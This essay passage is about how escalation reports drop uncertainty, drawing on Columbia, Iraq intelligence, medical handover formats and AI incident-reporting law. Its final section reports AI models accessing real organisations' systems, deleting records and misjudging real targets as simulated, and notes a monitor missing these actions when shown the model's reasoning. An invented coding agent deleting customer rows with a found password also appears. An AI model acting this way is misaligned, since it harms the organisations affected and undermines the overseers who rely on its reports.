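A more serious omission concerned the leading edge of the wing, which had carbon panels instead of tiles. The investigation concluded that the foam had broken one of these panels. The engineers had estimated the risk to them with a similar formula, which earlier tests had checked with ice. It predicted that ice would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not break through at that angle, though some of them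 were uncomfortable with this. The board found that nobody fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty in this analysis to the Mission Evaluation Room or to the managers above it.

The material shrank further on its way up. The engineers cut their briefing to 40 minutes to fit the schedule. When it reached the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions, it was a three-minute item.

### Was the slide a cause or a symptom?

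A better slide might not have changed anything. On 21 January, three days before the engineers' results were due, the chair of the Mission Management Team said at its meeting that she did not think they could do much about the foam, so it was not really a factor during the flight. She was mainly interested in whether NASA had been right to keep launching after earlier foam losses. The board describes a "rush" to the conclusion that the crew was safe, which can be heard in recordings of the team's meetings.

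Managers had also turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. The board thought this was backwards, because the people in charge of a dangerous operation should have to show that it is safe. Engineers at two NASA centres put their worries in e-mails that never reached the Mission Management Team. These failures happened before or outside the briefing, so a different heading would not have fixed them.

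The board shared this view of the causes. In a passage quoted by Spaceflight Now, it said that NASA's management of the shuttle programme was as much a cause of the accident as the foam. The board cited the slide as an example of poor technical communication, but did not claim that it doomed the crew. Even Tufte, the slide's best-known critic, later attributed roughly 1.3 of the two shuttle losses to failures of analysis and decision-making on the ground.

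The objection is largely right about Columbia, but that doesn't make the wording of reports unimportant, because the habit of repeating conclusions without their evidence had helped to form the managers' view. Two missions earlier, foam had come off the tank and hit a booster rocket. At the review before the next launch, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the flight. At the review before Columbia's launch, nobody mentioned the incident. During Columbia's flight, the chair looked up the reasoning that had helped to justify the previous launch and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. Each time the conclusion was repeated without its evidence, the foam looked more like a known and harmless problem.

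According to the board, the higher information travels in a hierarchy, the more people abbreviate and simplify it, until weak signals drop out. An escalation report can make it hard to miss that a conclusion has a weak basis, for instance with the heading "We have no tested way to predict this damage". An incurious manager could still have ignored that heading, but could not have mistaken it for reassurance.

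NASA's critics concluded instead that engineers should write technical reports rather than slides. Edward Tufte notes that two review boards took this view, and according to a post on his website, a NASA safety centre set up after the accident also wanted to curb "PowerPoint engineering". A full report would have preserved the assumptions for the engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, but it would not have helped in a three-minute discussion, where somebody would have had to summarise it again. Tufte gave more practical advice to a NASA group that estimated the shuttle's risks. He suggested one large sheet that ranked the risks, with the background to each estimate in a column beside it and more detailed sheets behind.

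### The bottom line and the details together

Broniatowski has applied fuzzy-trace theory to intelligence reports as well as to explanations of AI. He advises analysts to state the bottom line alongside the precise details, because readers who receive only details will work out their own gist, which may be wrong. His main example comes from the US Senate's 2004 inquiry into intelligence on Iraq.

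In 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes could have been for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, or for ordinary rockets. Iraq was not allowed to import tubes of this alloy wider than 75 millimetres because they could have nuclear uses, and these measured 81. In tests by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the tubes failed at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute, above the speed of about 90,000 at which a centrifuge would run. A reader who compares the figures will conclude that the tubes were both forbidden and strong enough for a centrifuge.

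Nuclear engineers at the Department of Energy read the same test differently. A tube that fails just above its working speed is not fit to run at that speed for long. They said that revving a car's engine to 6,500 rpm for a moment doesn't prove that the car can cross the country at 6,500 rpm. This comparison is less precise than the test results but far more useful to a policymaker.

Broniatowski draws several pieces of advice from such cases:

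- Get the gist from people who know the subject, because a layperson's gist can be just as clear and wrong.
- If experts disagree, look for a statement that covers both views and find out why they differ.
- Attach each detail to the part of the gist it supports.

For the coding agent, this would mean writing that it deleted customer records nobody had asked it to delete (1,312 rows), rather than giving only the count.

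The second piece of advice matters most for escalation. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy thought centrifuges were possible but rockets more likely. Before September 2002, the Director of Central Intelligence did not know all the agencies' views, so he could have passed only the CIA's view to the president. Analysts at a third agency found the CIA's presentation "very compelling". Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, since "these are for centrifuges" is simpler than "possibly centrifuges, more likely rockets".

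The example also shows a danger in the advice, because the CIA did communicate a clear gist, and its clarity probably made the error more persuasive. The Senate inquiry criticised the agencies for not explaining the details behind their conclusions, whereas Broniatowski stresses that more details alone would not have helped. Both can be right, since readers need the details to check the gist but can't understand them without it. An integrated statement such as "both uses are possible" can also absorb uncertainty, because it hides that one group of experts thought rockets the more likely use. A report should keep the balance of opinion as well as the disagreement.

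No experiment has tested this advice on senior officials reading real intelligence reports. Broniatowski lists the right mix of bottom line and detail as an open question.

### Structured handovers in medicine

Hospitals provide more evidence because their staff hand over patients several times a day. Many hospitals use SBAR, a fixed order for urgent messages: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor at night states the problem, the relevant history, what the nurse thinks is wrong, and what the doctor should do, in that order. The table applies the format to the invented database example.

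| Part | Message to the executive |
|---|---|
| Situation | An AI coding agent deleted 1,312 rows from the live customer database today. |
| Background | A developer had asked it only to speed up a report. It used a password it had found, which we have since revoked. |
| Assessment | The rows looked like duplicates, but we have not compared them with the backup, so we don't know whether customers have lost anything. |
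| Recommendation | Approve a restore tonight, and decide tomorrow at noon whether to inform customers. |

This is only slightly longer than the analyst's original message, and it contains the two facts the executive lacked. The order also makes it awkward for the writer to stop after the assessment without asking for anything.

In 2018, Müller, Jürgens and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of SBAR and patient safety, which measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, and the studies reported improvements in another 11 without testing them statistically. The reviewers called this moderate evidence of a benefit, particularly for telephone calls, and noted a lack of high-quality research.

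Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) ran a larger study of a related format called I-PASS, which covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, plans for what might go wrong, and a restatement by the receiver. They compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals from before and after the hospitals adopted it. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, while handovers took no longer. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients had become healthier. But the study had no control group, and the hospitals introduced the format together with training, observation and a campaign, so the format may account for only part of the improvement.

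Two parts of I-PASS have no fixed place in SBAR and would suit an escalation report. The first is planning for what might go wrong, so that the receiver knows which new facts should change the decision. The second is having the receiver restate the report, so that the sender can see what they understood and correct it while there is still time. If an executive replies, "So no customers were affected", the analyst can answer that nobody has checked yet.

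The comparison with medicine is limited because a doctor who takes over a patient can examine them directly. An executive usually can't examine an agent's log, and so depends much more on the report.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most computationally demanding AI models to report some incidents to a public authority. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the same of providers of high-risk systems. The two laws treat the contents of a report quite differently.

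| | SB 53 (as enacted) | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days after a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
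| Required contents | The date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model | No list in the article itself, which leaves guidance to the European Commission |
| Incomplete knowledge | The developer may amend its report | The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later |

SB 53's list is short enough to fill in quickly, and a plain statement helps officials who aren't AI specialists. But the list has no item for how sure the developer is, what it has not examined or what the office should do. A developer could meet all four requirements with a sentence like the head of department's in the example above. From 2027, the office must condense the reports into an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, so any doubt left out of the first report will be missing from the summary too.

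Article 73 handles uncertainty better. The duty to report begins once a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, so a provider can't wait for proof. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the evidence behind the report for any official who doubts the provider's conclusion.

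The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding for the most capable models. Its signatories commit to reporting, among other things, the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and how they recommend the authorities respond. The last item is the closest any of these texts comes to the "recommendation" in SBAR.

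### One AI incident in a paragraph

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a long account of four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected.

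The account corrects an earlier one. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

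This was uncertainty absorption, with an AI model as the first link in the reporting chain. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the July report passed on that conclusion even though the evidence pointed the other way. When Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had followed only about 1% of its actions with a clear acknowledgement of such evidence.

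One of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when the company tested it on the record of this incident. It flagged around 1% of the model's actions when it was also given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the actions and their results. This agrees with the earlier finding that monitors can do better without an agent's own account of its work.

Here are two invented summaries of the September account, neither of which contains a false statement:

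> AI models in four security exercises reached outside systems because of a partner's setup error. They kept to their task, did not hide anything, and in some cases tried to stop. The affected organisations have been informed, and newer models do better in tests.

> AI models attacked real organisations in runs that lasted ten hours or more, and one deleted records. The company had seen no warning of this in its tests before release. Its newest models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of simulated runs.

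The first version resembles the Columbia slide without its last line. The second leaves out that the company disputes how closely the simulations reflect real use. An executive couldn't judge from either version how firm its statements are.

Suppose an analyst at another AI company has to report on the case in September 2026 to an executive whose company runs similar exercises with outside partners. The analyst could write:

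> In four security exercises, Anthropic's models gained access to real organisations' systems because a setup error had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic is sure of this but less sure why the models carried on. Some wrote that everything was simulated despite strong signs that it was real, and one knew its target was real but assumed it was permitted. Anthropic has found no single cause in their training. A search of 481 million records found no other case as serious, but an earlier search had missed one. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident only briefly, and its account does not cover a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR, an independent evaluator, is to investigate. Signs that a model hid its actions or had aims beyond its task would make this more serious. We need to decide by Friday whether to pause our own exercises until someone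 has confirmed that they are offline.

It takes about a minute to read. The table gives the reason for each part.

| Part | What the executive could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What happened | Might think the harm was confined to a simulation |
| How sure the writer is | Might treat the explanation of the models' behaviour as being as firm as the facts of the access |
| What nobody has examined | Might take four incidents as the final count, all equally well understood |
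| What would change the judgement | Might not recognise which later news calls for a new decision |
| Which decision is needed | Might read the message with interest and do nothing |

The sentence about the search takes only seven words to say that an earlier search had missed a whole set of records. That limit matters because "no other case as serious" is a negative finding, and its value depends on how well the search worked. The earlier miss is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's second search as final. An executive doesn't need to know that the second search had two stages, first filtering the records for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, and then having Claude review those.

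The separate incident belongs in the paragraph because it bears on the decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test. Checking that an exercise is offline would therefore not prevent such an incident, and an executive who knew only about the setup error might think this check solved the whole problem.

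The paragraph lists signs of concealment or wider aims as facts that would change the judgement because Anthropic's assessment of severity rests on their absence. Anthropic found no such signs, and no coordination between agents. With wide access to records and staff, METR's investigation could confirm or overturn these findings. The paragraph should name METR for that reason, and also because Anthropic both built the models and wrote the account, so a reader who can't examine the evidence needs to know who else will.

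Most of the September account can stay behind links. The executive doesn't need the models' version numbers, the methods of the intrusions or the experiments on the models' inner workings, which Anthropic regards as weak evidence. The rates from the simulated runs can also stay there. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of them, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%, but Anthropic warns that an automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour. A one-paragraph report has no room for both the rates and that warning, and the rates would mislead without it.

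A reader making a different decision would need different details. An executive choosing which model to use in the exercises would need those rates, along with the warning, but not the search of 481 million records. A regulator deciding whether to require notification would want to know that Anthropic had informed all the affected parties, which the paragraph leaves out. The analyst therefore has to know what the reader is deciding before choosing what to keep. When that is unclear, asking takes less time than writing a longer report.
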